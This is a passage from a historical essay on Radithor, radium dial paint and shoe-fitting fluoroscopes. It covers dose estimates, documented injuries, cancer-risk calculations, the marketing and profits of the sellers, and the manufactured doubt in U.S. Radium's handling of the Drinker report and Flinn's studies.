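Alternatively, the bottles may have been stronger than the label stated. Bailey guaranteed at least 1 µCi of each kind of radium, and the body absorbs both kinds equally well. Byers would therefore have absorbed equal amounts from bottles that contained equal amounts, but he had absorbed 1.7 times as much radium-228 as radium-226. If he did drink 1,400 bottles, each contained on average about 1.2 µCi of radium-226 and 2.1 µCi of radium-228. The radium-228 figure is uncertain because only about 2% of the radium-228 in his body when he died had not yet decayed by 1965, so a small measurement error would cause a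 large error in the estimate.

Other customers drank a great deal of Radithor and lived. *Radium and Mesothorium Poisoning and Dosimetry and Instrumentation Techniques in Applied Radioactivity* (Evans, 1960) lists a person born in 1883 who drank it from 1926 to 1929 and was still alive some thirty years later, with 1.15 µCi of radium in the body, more than eleven times the 1941 limit. The Elgin formula gives an estimate of about 280 µCi of radium-226 entering the blood, four-fifths of what Byers absorbed. This person may have survived because they took in less radium-228, since a tooth indicated less than half as much of it as of radium-226.

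Time's *Radium Hangovers* describes a lighter Radithor drinker, a salesman who traded his guitar for four cases of 25 bottles each. He drank three cases, gave the fourth to his sister, and would have drunk more if the company had not gone out of business. If the bottles matched their label, the 75 he drank put about 30 µCi into his blood. He was still alive when Evans examined him at MIT.

Few customers can have come near Byers's dose. Bailey sold about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. By Argonne's weighting for radium-228, a person would have to drink about 143 bottles of label strength, or a bottle a day for nearly five months, to reach the lowest intake at which anyone in the study developed bone cancer. The bottles sold could have brought at most about 2,800 people to that level. Most people who tried a case or two probably came to no harm and could honestly recommend the product.

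The harm to Byers, however, was easy to trace. He had radium in his bones, his doctor had prescribed the product, and his jaw had decayed as the painters' had. His death became a public scandal because he was an identified victim and was also famous.

### Injuries to shop staff

The nearest thing to identified victims of the fluoroscope were people who worked with it. ORAU knows of no reported injuries to customers. Not Totally Rad (2008), a blog, found only anecdotal evidence that the machines had harmed anyone. Three cases recur in the literature, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

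H. Kopp, of the Finsen Institute in Copenhagen, described the best example of an injury from a shoe-fitting fluoroscope in the *British Medical Journal* in 1957. A 56-year-old woman saw doctors about severe pain and damaged skin on her right leg and foot. She had worked in a shoe shop for ten years, operating the fluoroscope 15 to 20 times a day. When children were frightened of it, she sometimes put her own foot in to show them that it did not hurt. The fullest retelling is in Amusing Planet's *The Shoe Fitting Machines That Blasted You With Radiation* (2019).

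ORAU seems to describe the same woman but reports the damage in her hands, while Amusing Planet and Not Totally Rad report it in her feet. X-rays cause this kind of injury, and in both versions she had put the injured part of her body in the beam.

The dose is also plausible, which makes the link about as strong as a single case can make it. At the American average of 13 roentgens, one demonstration a week would have given her foot nearly 7 gray a year. Estimates of the single dose that reddens skin range from about 3 to 6 gray. Skin tolerates more radiation when it is spread over many small doses, and her Danish machine may have been weaker than an American one, but she demonstrated it for ten years.

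The second victim was a shoe model whose burn was so severe that surgeons had to amputate her leg. ORAU takes this from H. Bavley's 1950 article in *National Safety News*, a magazine about accident prevention. The case is believable because X-rays can do such damage, but it is poorly documented. Nobody seems to have published a medical report giving her dose, the machine or how long she stood in it.

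The third link is the weakest. In 2007 Michael Smullen and David Bertler reported in the *Wisconsin Medical Journal* on a former shoe-shop worker with basal cell carcinoma on the sole of the foot. They considered the fluoroscope only a possible cause. Sunlight is the main cause of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. Soles get little sunlight, so the cancer is rare there, as Hone, Grandhi and Ingraffea point out in *Basal Cell Carcinoma on the Sole* (2016).

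Basal cell carcinoma of the sole is rare, which suggests an unusual cause but doesn't show which one. It may also be less rare than it looks. *Basal cell carcinoma of the sole* (Roth, Stern and colleagues, 1995) counted only 22 earlier reports and added 20 new cases from the sole and the adjoining edges of the foot, almost doubling the total.

Smullen and Bertler thought a shop worker might have received up to 0.5 sieverts a year. That dose would raise the risk of cancer, but it is about ten times the highest exposure Lewis and Caplan found when they monitored sales staff. German doctors have described a cancer on the edge of a 72-year-old customer's foot. She remembered regular X-ray shoe fittings in her youth, as many people her age could.

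### A child in the shoe shop

The great majority of people exposed by the fluoroscope were customers, and the harm to them is estimated by calculation. The figures here are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose a child receives a whole-body dose of 5 millisieverts from shoe fittings during childhood. In the late-1940s measurements that ORAU cites, the pelvis received 0.3 to 1.7 millisieverts per fitting, so it would reach 5 millisieverts after 3 to 17 fittings. The chest and head were further from the tube and received less, so the whole-body average would take more fittings to reach 5. A child whose parents bought shoes two or three times a year could easily have had that many.

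Suppose also that the added risk of cancer is 5.5% per sievert. This is the figure that the International Commission on Radiological Protection adopted in 2007 for a population of all ages, using the linear no-threshold model. Then:

Added risk to one child = 0.005 × 5.5% = 0.0275%, or about 1 in 3,600

Added cancers among ten million children = 10,000,000 × 0.000275 = 2,750

Ten million children would be about a thousand per machine in the United States. British machines had a tenth of the output, so their risk would be nearer 1 in 36,000. But the risk could be higher than the illustration suggests, because children are more sensitive to radiation than adults.

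Neither a parent nor a doctor could notice a risk of 1 in 3,600. If about 42 in 100 people develop cancer anyway, a doctor whose 2,000 patients had all used the fluoroscope as children would see about 840 cancers over the patients' lifetimes, plus about half a case caused by the fluoroscope.

A national study would hardly do better at detecting the harm. If researchers could follow all ten million children until death and compare them with ten million otherwise identical people who had never used a fluoroscope, each group would have about 4.2 million cancers. Chance alone would produce a gap of 2,750 or more about one time in five, so a statistician would not conclude that the machines had caused any harm. In practice no such study was possible, because shops kept no record of whose feet they had X-rayed.

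The numbers are even smaller for wearers of radium watches. If we treat the annual dose of 0.03 millisieverts as a dose to the whole body, a million people wearing one for a year would develop fewer than two extra cancers in total.

People who suspect that a shoe-fitting X-ray machine harmed them have no way to find out. An 80-year-old reader who used one as a child wonders, in a comment on Amusing Planet's article, whether it caused a pair of hammer toes, and adds, "I do not think I will ever know." Tight shoes are a more likely cause. Very large doses can disturb the growth of a child's bones, but Lewis and Caplan estimated that this would take about 300 roentgens, or 23 average American fittings in quick succession.

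The same uncertainty would have defeated a customer's case in court. In *Fluoroscopic X-Ray Shoe Fitting Devices*, an American law review article, Weisberger (1957) called the machines seriously harmful unless their use was closely controlled, but thought an injured person would find it "virtually impossible" to make out a case of negligence against the shop. A customer with cancer at 50 would have had to show that the cause was a machine she had stood in at eight, and not medical X-rays, natural radiation or chance. If she had been to several shops, she would also have had to show which shop's machine was responsible.

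### Objections to the linear model

The estimate of 2,750 cancers depends on the linear model, which assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. There are serious objections to this assumption. The risk per sievert was estimated largely from people who received much more than 5 millisieverts, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received most of their dose in an instant. Children in shoe shops received small doses months apart, which gave their cells time to repair the damage.

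The radium cases are the best-known evidence that it may not. In 1974 Evans reported no radium cancers among 503 people whose skeletons had received less than 10 gray, while 28% of those who had received more developed one. Evans believed there was a "practical threshold", because the latency seemed to lengthen as the dose fell, until the cancer would take longer to appear than the person had left to live. Argonne's plot of latency against intake for all the bone cancers did not support this idea, although the painter whose cancer took 63 years to appear fits it well.

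Other scientists tried to fit straight lines to the same kind of data. In 1970 Goss calculated that a linear model predicted 3.4 cancers among 406 people with low doses, but none had occurred. The chance of seeing none if the model were true was 3.1%, or 1.9% with Argonne's cases included. Goss judged this evidence too weak to reject the model, although both probabilities were below the usual 5% threshold for doing so.

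John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin argued in 1971 that the data neither disproved a linear model nor established a safe threshold. Evans replied that the odds of their own line fitting the data so badly by chance were less than 1 in 200 million. In his last analysis, in 1994, Rowland found that the bone cancer data fitted a curve rising with roughly the cube of the intake as well as they fitted a model with no risk below 79 µCi.

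Leukaemia is also hard to reconcile with the model. Radiation causes it readily, and radium settles in bone, right beside the marrow. Spiers and colleagues applied the official 1977 risk estimates to 693 women whose radium levels had been measured. They predicted 4.7 cases, including those that would have occurred anyway, but there were only two.

These findings do not settle whether shoe-shop fluoroscopes caused harm. Alpha particles from radium hit bone at very short range, while the fluoroscope's X-rays passed through the whole thickness of the body, so risk may rise with dose differently for the two. A group of 503 people is also too small to reveal a very small risk. If each person had faced an added cancer risk of 1 in 3,600, the group would have had an expected 0.14 extra cancers, so finding none is likely whether or not the risk exists.

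Another objection is that the International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against multiplying trivial doses by large populations to estimate deaths, because the uncertainty in the risk grows along with the total. By that standard, 2,750 is a guide to the possible scale of the harm and should not go into a death toll. The true number could be zero or several thousand, and shops, parents and family doctors could not have told the difference from what they saw.

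## Who profited, and how the products were sold

Few customers could see that these products might harm them, but sellers knew exactly what the products earned. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why such a difference matters in politics. For example, a law might save a million people one dollar each and cost a single firm half a million dollars. The firm would spend $100,000 on lobbyists to stop it. Hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to fight for one dollar, especially since people who stayed home would get the dollar too. The firm would probably win, even though the public would have gained twice what the firm would have lost.

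The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fell on a few people or on many. When a policy would greatly benefit a few people at everyone else's expense, those few usually get their way. A ban on a dangerous product, by contrast, makes many people a little safer and costs a few firms a lot of money. Wilson thought such laws could pass, but usually only when someone outside the industry roused the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

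On this account, a dangerous product stays on sale because a few people gain a lot from it while many each lose a little. This can explain the delays only if someone earned enough to make a political fight worthwhile and the people who were losing knew they were losing.

### Selling the fluoroscope

The makers of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes did not earn much. Jacob Lowe's machine cost $900, and Matthew Adrian's brother recalled selling about one a month for $850 to $950, according to ORAU. That is about $11,000 a year before costs. The trade grew, but even 10,000 machines at $900 each would have brought in only $9 million, spread over 30 years and several firms.

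ORAU lists four American makers around 1950, few enough to act together easily. They did so at least once, when they asked an association of industrial hygienists for a single national safety standard. But an industry with sales of perhaps $300,000 a year could not have paid for a large campaign against a ban.

The shops had more at stake, because they used the machine to sell shoes. In its installation directions, Adrian advised them to put it in the centre of the store, facing the women's and children's departments, where sales were heaviest. The machine gave shops some of medicine's authority, but Adrian told them to refer customers to a doctor if they wanted a bare foot examined for a bone condition.

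Much of the advertising targeted mothers. The Henry Ford connects it with "scientific motherhood", the expectation that a good mother would use the latest technology and expert advice to raise her children. Salespeople often recommended a foot X-ray every year or even every quarter, like a medical check-up, and each visit was a chance to sell another pair of shoes. Adrian's manual included the unverified statistic that 75% of people wore shoes too small for them.

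One advertisement, which the SPARK Museum quotes, warned that a child's soft foot would fit into almost any shoe without pain, so the child could not tell whether the shoe fitted. Parents who believed this could no longer rely on asking the child.

Adrian also supplied a radio script with a blank for the shop's name. It urged parents not to buy shoes "blindly" and described the Seal of Commendation from *Parents' Magazine* as "a symbol of safety and quality to millions of parents". Adrian was using the seal in the late 1940s, around the time surveys found that most machines exceeded the industry's own radiation limit. It is unclear what the magazine had checked.

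Articles for shoe retailers were more candid about the machine. They seldom claimed that it improved the fit, according to Wisconsin 101, perhaps because it showed the foot only from above. They recommended it as a way to back up the salesman's advice and steer customers towards more expensive shoes.

O. C. Hartridge, who founded the Pedoscope Company, wrote in 1937 that the machine impressed customers with the shop's reliability. Smithsonian magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids* reports that he added, "it puts the onus on them" when people insisted on the wrong shoes. In at least one survey, salesmen called the machine a sales gimmick. A former shoe clerk interviewed in the 1990s said it had not helped him size customers, and he knew no salesperson who felt it had helped them.

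### Why every shop bought one

If the machine was little help in fitting shoes, shops most likely spent $900 on it to compete with other shops. A shoe shop in Sturgeon Bay, Wisconsin, displayed an enamel sign reading "We feature X-Ray", which Wisconsin 101's *X-Ray Shoe Fitting Machine* describes as promoting a special service.

The table uses invented figures to show how this could work in a town with two shoe shops. Each shop makes $5,000 a year in profit when neither has a machine. A machine costs $100 a year, and if only one shop has one, it takes $500 of profit from the other.

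| One shop's yearly profit (invented figures) | Rival has no machine | Rival has a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shop has no machine | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Shop buys a machine | $5,400 | $4,900 |

Whatever its rival does, each shop is $400 better off with a machine than without one. Both shops therefore buy, and each ends up with $4,900, which is $100 less than if neither had bought. A shop that then scrapped its machine alone would lose $400. A ban covering both shops would make each $100 better off.

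Shops in this position would have had no reason to oppose a ban, even though each used its machine to compete for customers. When health officers in Los Angeles raised the alarm in 1950, shop owners said they kept their machines because parents demanded them. Competition between shops makes that claim plausible, but it was also a convenient excuse. ORAU suspects that the shops were just as glad to be rid of the machines in the end.

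This conclusion depends on the assumption that the machine only moved customers between shops. If it also persuaded parents to buy shoes sooner, or to buy more expensive ones, all the shops could have gained. An extra $200 a year for each shop with a machine would raise the $4,900 in the table to $5,100, more than either shop earned when neither had one. The shops would then have shared an interest in defending the machines. The makers hoped for extra sales, but there seem to be no figures showing whether shops made them.

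Most customers thought they benefited too. "Kiddies love it!" a Canadian trade journal reported in 1947. Paul Frame, the health physicist who curates ORAU's collection, grew up in Toronto and remembers friends going into shoe shops just to put their feet in the machine. It was fun and free, but it meant that some children were X-rayed without even buying shoes.

Olson's argument is about people who know what they stand to lose and still fail to organize. Before about 1950, hardly any parents had heard that fluoroscopes were risky. After that, parents did not need to organize, since they could refuse to let their children use the machines. His argument can therefore explain at most the last ten of the fluoroscope's 40 years in American shops.

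### Making a market for radium

Radium producers had far more money at stake. In 1911 Joseph Flannery, a Pittsburgh businessman, founded the Standard Chemical Company to extract radium from Colorado ore. Maria Rentetzi's *The Radium Industry in the United States* (2022) reports that producing one gram required 500 tons of ore, 500 tons of chemicals, 1,000 tons of coal and 10,000 tons of purified water. By 1914 the company had invested $135,000, but there were almost no buyers in America.

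At first the company sent most of its radium to Europe, but the First World War cut that trade sharply. It then redoubled its efforts to create a market at home, combining its own medical research with vigorous marketing to doctors (Lubenau and Landa, 2019, *Radium City*). By 1914 the company had lobbied the American Medical Association into approving the first radioactive water treatment, according to Popular Science's *The radioactive 'miracle water' that killed its believers*. Rentetzi told the magazine that radium "became mainstream because the radium industry wanted this to happen".

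The fight over who would own radium ore is the best example of Olson's argument in this history. In 1913 and 1914 the Department of the Interior and its allies in Congress tried to withdraw public land containing radium from private claims. Many doctors and scientists wanted a federal monopoly because they feared losing access to radium for treating cancer. A handful of mining companies stood to lose their business. Congress held hearings but did not pass the bill, and Rentetzi attributes much of its defeat to the radium companies, above all Standard Chemical.

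The two sides argued about supply, not safety. Still, the outcome left American radium with companies that needed new uses for it, while European governments kept much of theirs for laboratories and physicians. The contrast was not absolute. According to an account that Frame quotes, Switzerland had so many radium painters that people recognized them in dark streets by their glowing hair.

Standard Chemical's success was also brief. Mines in the Belgian Congo began supplying much richer ore, and in the early 1920s their owner planned to sell radium at $70,000 a gram, about what it cost American companies to produce. Standard Chemical stopped production and began reselling Belgian radium. The largest American producer was therefore already in decline when Martland published his findings on the dial painters in 1925, and it had much less business left to defend. Between 1928 and 1930 its directors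 cut the face value of its shares from $1.5 million to $15,000.

The victims included some of the company's own staff. Glenn Kammer, Paul Hague and Charles Viol, who had handled its radium for years, died in 1927 and 1928, aged 39, 34 and 42. Viol ran the company's research laboratories and edited its journal. His decision to keep working with radium after it had burned his hands and forearm and he had developed cancer is hard to explain by greed.

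### William Bailey and Radithor

Bailey comes closest to the popular idea of a seller who knew better. According to ORAU, his first known fraud was advertising a new car for about $600. He received some 1,500 orders, presumably each with a $50 deposit, but his factory was an abandoned sawmill containing one box of tools. He was arrested in 1915 and spent 30 days in prison. In 1918 a court fined him for fraudulent claims about "Las-I-Go for Superb Manhood", a supposed cure for impotence.

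Bailey began selling radium products in the early 1920s, with Arium tablets and a gland device called the Radiendocrinator. He also ran a company selling medicines made with thorium, another radioactive element. In 1927, while Radithor was on sale, he pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. He later ran three more businesses selling radioactive products and then sold seaweed tablets, which he said would relieve 32 conditions.

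Radithor probably made him more money than any of the others. He sold over 400,000 bottles at a dollar each, and ORAU puts the profit margin at about 400%. A seller cannot keep more than 100% of the price, so this must mean a profit of four times the cost:

Cost of a bottle = $1.00 ÷ 5 = $0.20

Profit on a bottle = $1.00 − $0.20 = $0.80

Profit on 400,000 bottles = 400,000 × $0.80 = $320,000

The price of radium makes this believable. At $70,000 a gram, the microgram of radium-226 in a bottle of label strength cost 7 cents, about a third of the 20 cents. The rest had to cover the radium-228, the water, the bottle and any other costs Bailey counted.

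Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that Radithor contained less radium than he stated, and nobody did. The offer made commercial sense because buyers could not tell radium water from plain water, and, according to the journalist Greg Daugherty, many products that used radium's name probably contained none. Only a seller who used real radium could safely make such an offer. Bailey also guaranteed that Radithor was "harmless in every respect", but he offered no reward for disproving that claim.

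Bailey sold Radithor through doctors as well as directly to the public. Bailey Radium Laboratories' *Modern Treatment of the Endocrine Glands with Radium Water* (1925) was a booklet for physicians who might recommend the tonic, and a pamphlet from about 1926 included a blank order form. His advertising eventually claimed that Radithor relieved more than 150 complaints, from heart disease to wrinkles.

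Sick History's *Toxic Tonics* reports that doctors received 17% of the price of every dose they recommended. If so, the 1,400 bottles of Radithor that Eben Byers was said to have drunk could have earned his doctor $238. The claim is plausible but needs better support, because this popular website also says a Radithor bottle held two ounces, which is four times the actual size.

Charles Moyar, the doctor who prescribed Radithor to Byers, may not have done so mainly for money. After Byers died, Moyar said that he had drunk as much radium water as Byers or more, and that he was active and healthy at 51. Time's *Radium Drinks* reported in 1932 that Byers had recommended the tonic to friends and sent them cases of it. One friend, Mary Hill, had died the previous autumn, also of radium poisoning according to the magazine. Satisfied customers like Byers advertised Radithor for free, and their friends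 had more reason to trust them than to trust Bailey.

Bailey seems to have drunk Radithor himself. He cited his heavy consumption of it as proof that it was safe, and researchers who exhumed his body about 20 years after his death found it highly radioactive. He died of bladder cancer in 1949. It is doubtful that radium was the probable cause, as Popular Science says, because bladder cancer is not one of the two cancers that the American studies firmly linked to radium. The radium in his bones suggests that Bailey, though a fraud, believed in his product, but he could also have absorbed some of that radium while making the tonic.

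Olson's argument requires that a few people profit while many people each lose a little. Radithor's profits did go to very few people, but its customers' losses were not small. Robley Evans estimated that Bailey had more than 1,000 customers, according to Devanney. If there were only 1,000, they drank an average of 400 bottles and spent $400 each. The true number may have been much larger, but the heaviest drinkers certainly lost a great deal, and most of them did not know it until they fell ill. Bailey also did not behave like a powerful lobby. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered him in 1931 to stop calling Radithor harmless, he did not contest the charges.

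### Selling the glow

In the First World War, the armed forces wanted compasses, gun sights and aircraft instruments marked with radium paint so that men could read them in the dark. The company that became U.S. Radium hired young women to paint them. One of these women, Grace Fryer, started in 1917 and earned more than three times the average factory wage, according to *Glow in the Dark Tragedy* (Carter, 2018). The painters therefore profited too, although nobody had told them about the risk.

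After the war, the Radium Luminous Material Corporation needed other buyers. In *The Power of Radium at Your Disposal*, a 1921 advertisement for its Undark paint, the company told manufacturers that the paint had "many obvious advantages" for sales. It offered to apply the paint itself or to supply powder that manufacturers could mix with adhesive and brush on, which would bring radium into their own workshops. Standard Chemical sold a competing paint called Luna, and a subsidiary of another radium producer sold Marvelite. There were perhaps 50 painting studios with more than 2,000 dial painters, according to Elite Learning's *The Radium Dial Tragedy Over X-posed*.

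The radium that American women gave Marie Curie in 1921 cost $100,000 a gram. At that price, the 0.2 microcuries in an average watch cost two cents, so manufacturers could afford to put radium on almost anything. By 1920 they were using it on house numbers, theatre seats, slipper buttons, fish bait and the eyes of toy animals.

In the 1920s some makers also added radium-228 to their paint, because it was cheaper than radium-226 and made the paint grow brighter for about its first five years. Radium-228 was a by-product of the thorium used in gas lamps, and the paint brightened as it decayed into thorium-228, which gives off alpha particles. But it was also more likely than radium-226 to give the painters bone cancer. Makers had stopped adding it by 1930.

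According to WordDisk's online encyclopaedia entry *Undark*, U.S. Radium's home painting kit contained Undark. Similar products were sold for decades. ORAU's *Hi-Test Radium Touch-up Kit for Watches (ca. 1950s)* describes a kit of radium paint, adhesive, thinner, a glass rod and a brush. According to the instructions, "a perfect factory job is assured by even a beginner". A beginner who pointed the brush with their lips would have swallowed radium as the dial painters had, though far less.

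The painters were a fairly small group, many of them knew one another, and some lost their lives, so they do not fit the pattern of many people who each lose a little. By Olson's reasoning, they should have organized more readily than shoe-shop customers, and five of them did sue together. Their main disadvantages were that they had little money and that the illness took years to appear.

Lip-pointing was also much less valuable to the companies than the paint. It gave a fine line quickly, but factories could use pens, presses or cloths instead and still sell the same dials. That probably helps explain why they gave it up much sooner than the paint.

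The paint lasted partly because it was useful, not only because it was profitable. A pilot could read an altimeter at night without a lamp, and a soldier could read a compass without showing a light to the enemy. People who wore luminous watches got a smaller benefit at a very small risk. The military would have wanted luminous instruments even without advertising, but it is hard to imagine anyone wanting radium water or glowing toy eyes without it.

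## Honest disagreement and manufactured doubt

Sellers who stand to lose money from a warning have a reason to dispute the evidence behind it. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), the epidemiologist David Michaels described how companies hire scientists to find fault with unwelcome studies, pay for studies of their own, and ask officials to wait for better evidence. His title adapts a line from a 1969 tobacco company memo, "Doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found the same methods in disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. Some of the scientists they described seem to have cared more about preventing government interference in business than about pay.

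Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a seller creates or prolongs, by funding, selecting or suppressing research, to avoid control. Honest error is believing something false because the available evidence supports it. In a real scientific dispute, the evidence supports more than one answer, and both sides publish what they find. Harrison Martland and Frederick Flinn had such a dispute in October 1925 over where radium settles in the body, and Flinn was closer to the truth. Fourteen months later, Flinn published a paper that is much harder to defend.

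### Why doctors believed in radium

Doctors who recommended radium had respectable support. The American Medical Association worried mainly about products that contained too little of it, and a May 1915 advertisement for radium preparations in the journal *Radium* included a statement of the Association's acceptance. The Standard Chemical Company had started the journal in 1913 so that doctors could record their results. Argonne National Laboratory considers the experiments serious investigations, while Coursey describes *Radium* as a company magazine that Standard Chemical's staff used to promote internal treatment. Both could be right, because doctors could report exactly what they saw even though the journal's owner profited from good results and had little reason to look for bad ones.

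Most early patients did seem well. Frederick Proescher of Standard Chemical injected 16 arthritis patients with a total of 70 to 350 µCi each, and any bone cancers this caused would usually have taken many years to appear. Arthritis also comes and goes, so some patients would have improved anyway. Few doctors followed patients long enough to learn more. One Midwestern clinic treated 116 people with radium in the 1920s, but researchers did not identify them until the early 1970s, when few were still alive.

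Blood tests could be reassuring too. C. Everett Field, a New York physician who had briefly managed a radium seller's office, gave radium injections to wealthy patients. In 1921 he published a protest against F. C. Wood, the director of a cancer research institute, who had reportedly said that radium, if it affected red blood cells at all, killed them. Field replied that he had given more than 7,000 injections since 1913 and had seen a remarkable rise in red cells every time but one. The United States Radium Corporation included a summary of his protest in *Abstracts of Selected Articles on Radium and Radium Therapy* (1922), a book it produced for doctors.

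Field may have seen such a rise after small doses, but Wood's warning was correct for large ones. Several dial painters later died of anaemia. Field's count of injections is also doubtful. In 1926 he wrote that he had given 6,000 in the previous 12 years. Both figures can be right only if he gave at least 1,000 more injections in the first year or so than in all the years after 1921.

Field and other doctors took radium themselves. He died of a brain haemorrhage in 1951, aged 81, and the radium in his body showed that about 92 µCi had entered his blood. That year Findley John, a Midwestern physician, told an interviewer that he had taken about 1,000 µCi and given his wife about 200. Argonne later estimated that 711 µCi had entered his blood and 508 µCi had entered hers. John was then 82.

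A doctor's own good health was persuasive but misleading evidence. Field's intake was just under the lowest at which anyone in the American studies developed bone cancer, and John was luckier than many of his patients, at least six of whom developed radium cancers. Another man who took John's radium, a dental surgeon and physician, already had a large amount in his body in 1929. He would have looked like a success for more than twenty years before he died in 1953, at 79, of aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops making enough blood cells.

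Some evidence against radium existed even before the First World War. In 1912 a pathologist told the Berlin Medical Society about a woman who had died within a month of treatment for arthritis with thorium-X, a short-lived form of radium. The pathologist had no doubt that the injections had killed her. Doctors who heard of the case could still take it as a warning against large doses only.

Some experts also feared that radium's dangers could threaten its use in a treatment that worked. Radium applied from outside the body could shrink tumours, and Charles Norris, the chief medical examiner of New York, wrote that unknown dangers "might seriously injure the therapeutic use of radium" (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996, *Radium girls*). Despite this worry, Norris took part in the autopsy that found radium in the body of the painter Amelia Maggia.

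### U.S. Radium and the Harvard report

A state official suspected radium more than a year before U.S. Radium called in outside experts. After a doctor reported a painter's decayed jaw in 1922, New Jersey officials searched the factory for phosphorus, a known cause of jaw decay, found none, and passed the factory as safe. But Martin Szamatolski of the state health department wrote in January 1923 that he believed radium had damaged the jaw, and he repeated this in April after an analysis of the paint. Sharpe's *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters* calls his opinion unsupported but accurate.

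It is less clear what the company knew. Sabin von Sochocky, who left it in 1922, reportedly told the painters' lawyer, Raymond Berry, that he had known the work was injuring the women and that colleagues had blocked his attempts to make it safer. The claim comes from one of Berry's letters, cited in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers and the Dynamics of Occupational Disease* (DeVille and Steiner, 1997), and von Sochocky died before he could testify. A federal judge who reviewed the scientific literature in 1935 concluded that the company had no reason to know of the hazard between 1917 and 1920.

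Kovarik and Neuzil disagree, noting that U.S. Radium's own book for doctors listed dozens of references on radium's dangers, some from as early as 1906. This shows that the company knew radium could injure people, but most of the known injuries were burns from radium outside the body, so the book doesn't show that anyone there knew what would happen to a woman who swallowed a little every day.

In the spring of 1924 the company's president, Arthur Roeder, asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to inspect the factory. Drinker went in April with his wife, Katherine Drinker, and William Castle. Sharpe believes that Roeder asked them about zinc poisoning, not radium. They found that dust from the workroom glowed in the dark, as did the painters' hair, faces and corsets, and that almost every worker had abnormal blood. When Drinker warned the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, about the sores on his hands,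 Leman scoffed. His disbelief was apparently sincere, since he was risking his own health, and he died a year later.

Drinker reported in June that conditions in the factory had almost certainly caused the illness, and recommended precautions. Roeder wrote back four times that month. At various times he argued that other factories had no such trouble, that the evidence was circumstantial, and that lawsuits made it impossible to publish. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), he also blamed an infection from outside the factory and cited an internal report that refuted Drinker's, but refused to let Drinker see it.

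When the Harvard team decided to publish anyway, Roeder threatened to sue. The company's lawyer wrote that he was "astonished". He said he did not expect scientists to falsify their findings, but he did expect them to withhold a damaging report that the company had ordered to prepare for lawsuits.

New Jersey's labour department had received a version of the report stating that "every girl is in perfect condition". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard colleague of the Drinkers and an authority on industrial disease, learned of it and wrote to Katherine Drinker in April 1925 to ask whether Roeder could have issued a forged report in Drinker's name. Cecil Drinker then sent the department the original, and the team published its paper that August.

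Withholding a report and giving officials an altered one is manufactured doubt. But Roeder's point about the other factories was reasonable. New Jersey's paint contained more radium-228, which causes harm sooner, and its painters worked on paper dials with a watery paint that made brushes lose their points. Many other factories used an oil varnish, which tasted bitter and which painters could apply with a metal pen. DeVille and Steiner note that even Berry, in December 1927, thought the lack of known cases elsewhere counted against his own clients.

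There were cases elsewhere, but few people had heard of them. Frances Splettstocher, who painted dials at the Waterbury Clock Company in Connecticut, died in February 1925, aged 21, a month after falling ill with a rotting jaw. Her father worked for the same firm and told an official that he did not dare complain. Quigley (2002) reports that Waterbury Clock banned lip-pointing soon afterwards and spent almost $90,000 on sixteen women between 1926 and 1936, in private settlements that never reached the courts or newspapers. In June 1925, Roeder told the press that some fifty other factories did similar work and "never before has anything come up". He may not have known about Splettstocher. The later settlements helped his argument persist by keeping evidence against it from the public.

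### Frederick Flinn changes his mind

Flinn began studying the painters in March 1925. By then, Roeder knew that Drinker's report would not help him. Flinn was an assistant professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University and had a doctorate but no medical degree. He sought out former painters and offered to examine them. He told one, Grace Fryer, that her health was as good as his own, and another man in the room emphatically agreed. Fryer later learned that the other man was a vice president of U.S. Radium.

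In December 1926 Flinn published his results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, writing that "an industrial hazard does not exist in the painting of luminous dials." He reported that five employees at the Orange factory had died of a cause nobody could determine, but he attributed the painters' illnesses to bacteria, syphilis and other conditions. Earlier that year he had privately admitted to the Drinkers that he felt the radioactive paint was indirectly to blame, adding that he was not saying so out loud.

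A single patient seems to have changed Flinn's public position. Elizabeth Dunn, another Waterbury painter, had broken her leg when she tripped on a dance floor without falling. Measurements showed about 100 µCi of radium in her body, and after she died in 1927, Flinn wrote that radium was at least part of the cause. In 1928 he wrote that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble", though by a mechanism nobody had suspected. This annoyed Martland, who had been publishing on the subject since 1925.

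Yet in the spring of 1928 Flinn was also telling reporters that he had found no radioactivity in the five painters who were suing U.S. Radium, and that they might survive. He had tested them in April with an electroscope, reportedly holding it two or three feet away, or where a table blocked the rays. Martland had placed his 18 inches from Sarah Maillefer. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so compared with Martland's reading Flinn's would have been:

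At 2 feet: (18 ÷ 24)² = 0.56, or 56% as strong

At 3 feet: (18 ÷ 36)² = 0.25, or 25% as strong

A human body is not a small source, so the real loss would have been less. Distance alone could have hidden a weak signal but not a strong one, and a table in the way would have made detection harder. In November three men tested the same women and found radioactivity in all five. According to Coursey, two of them, Herman Schlundt and Howard Barker, had also taken part in Flinn's test. The third, the radiation physicist Gioacchino Failla, took Flinn's place.

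### The letter of June 1928

On 18 June 1928, soon after U.S. Radium settled with the five women, Clarence Lee, by then its president, wrote to New York City's health commissioner to defend the company. He said that the work was easy and that the company had, as a kindness, hired "cripples" and others whom no other industry would employ, so the public now blamed radium for whatever ailments those workers had. Roeder had made much the same argument in 1925. The argument could not account for the radium that Martland had measured in the women's bodies.

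Lee acknowledged that Drinker had suspected radium in 1924. He dismissed Frederick Hoffman, the insurance statistician who had reported the cluster of diseased jaws, as "not a physician and having no knowledge regarding radium". He praised Flinn's work as undoubtedly the most thorough study of the subject, without mentioning that Flinn was not a physician either. Lee conceded that Flinn had since found one case to which radioactivity had contributed.

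Argonne points out that the letter does not mention Martland, who had published his findings in a leading medical journal and firmly blamed radium. Lee's statements were mostly true, but a commissioner who knew only what the letter said would have been misled into thinking that the case against radium rested on a suspicion, a statistician and one unlucky woman. The passages that Argonne reprints also leave out the company's efforts to stop Drinker from publishing.

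### The shoe trade's denials
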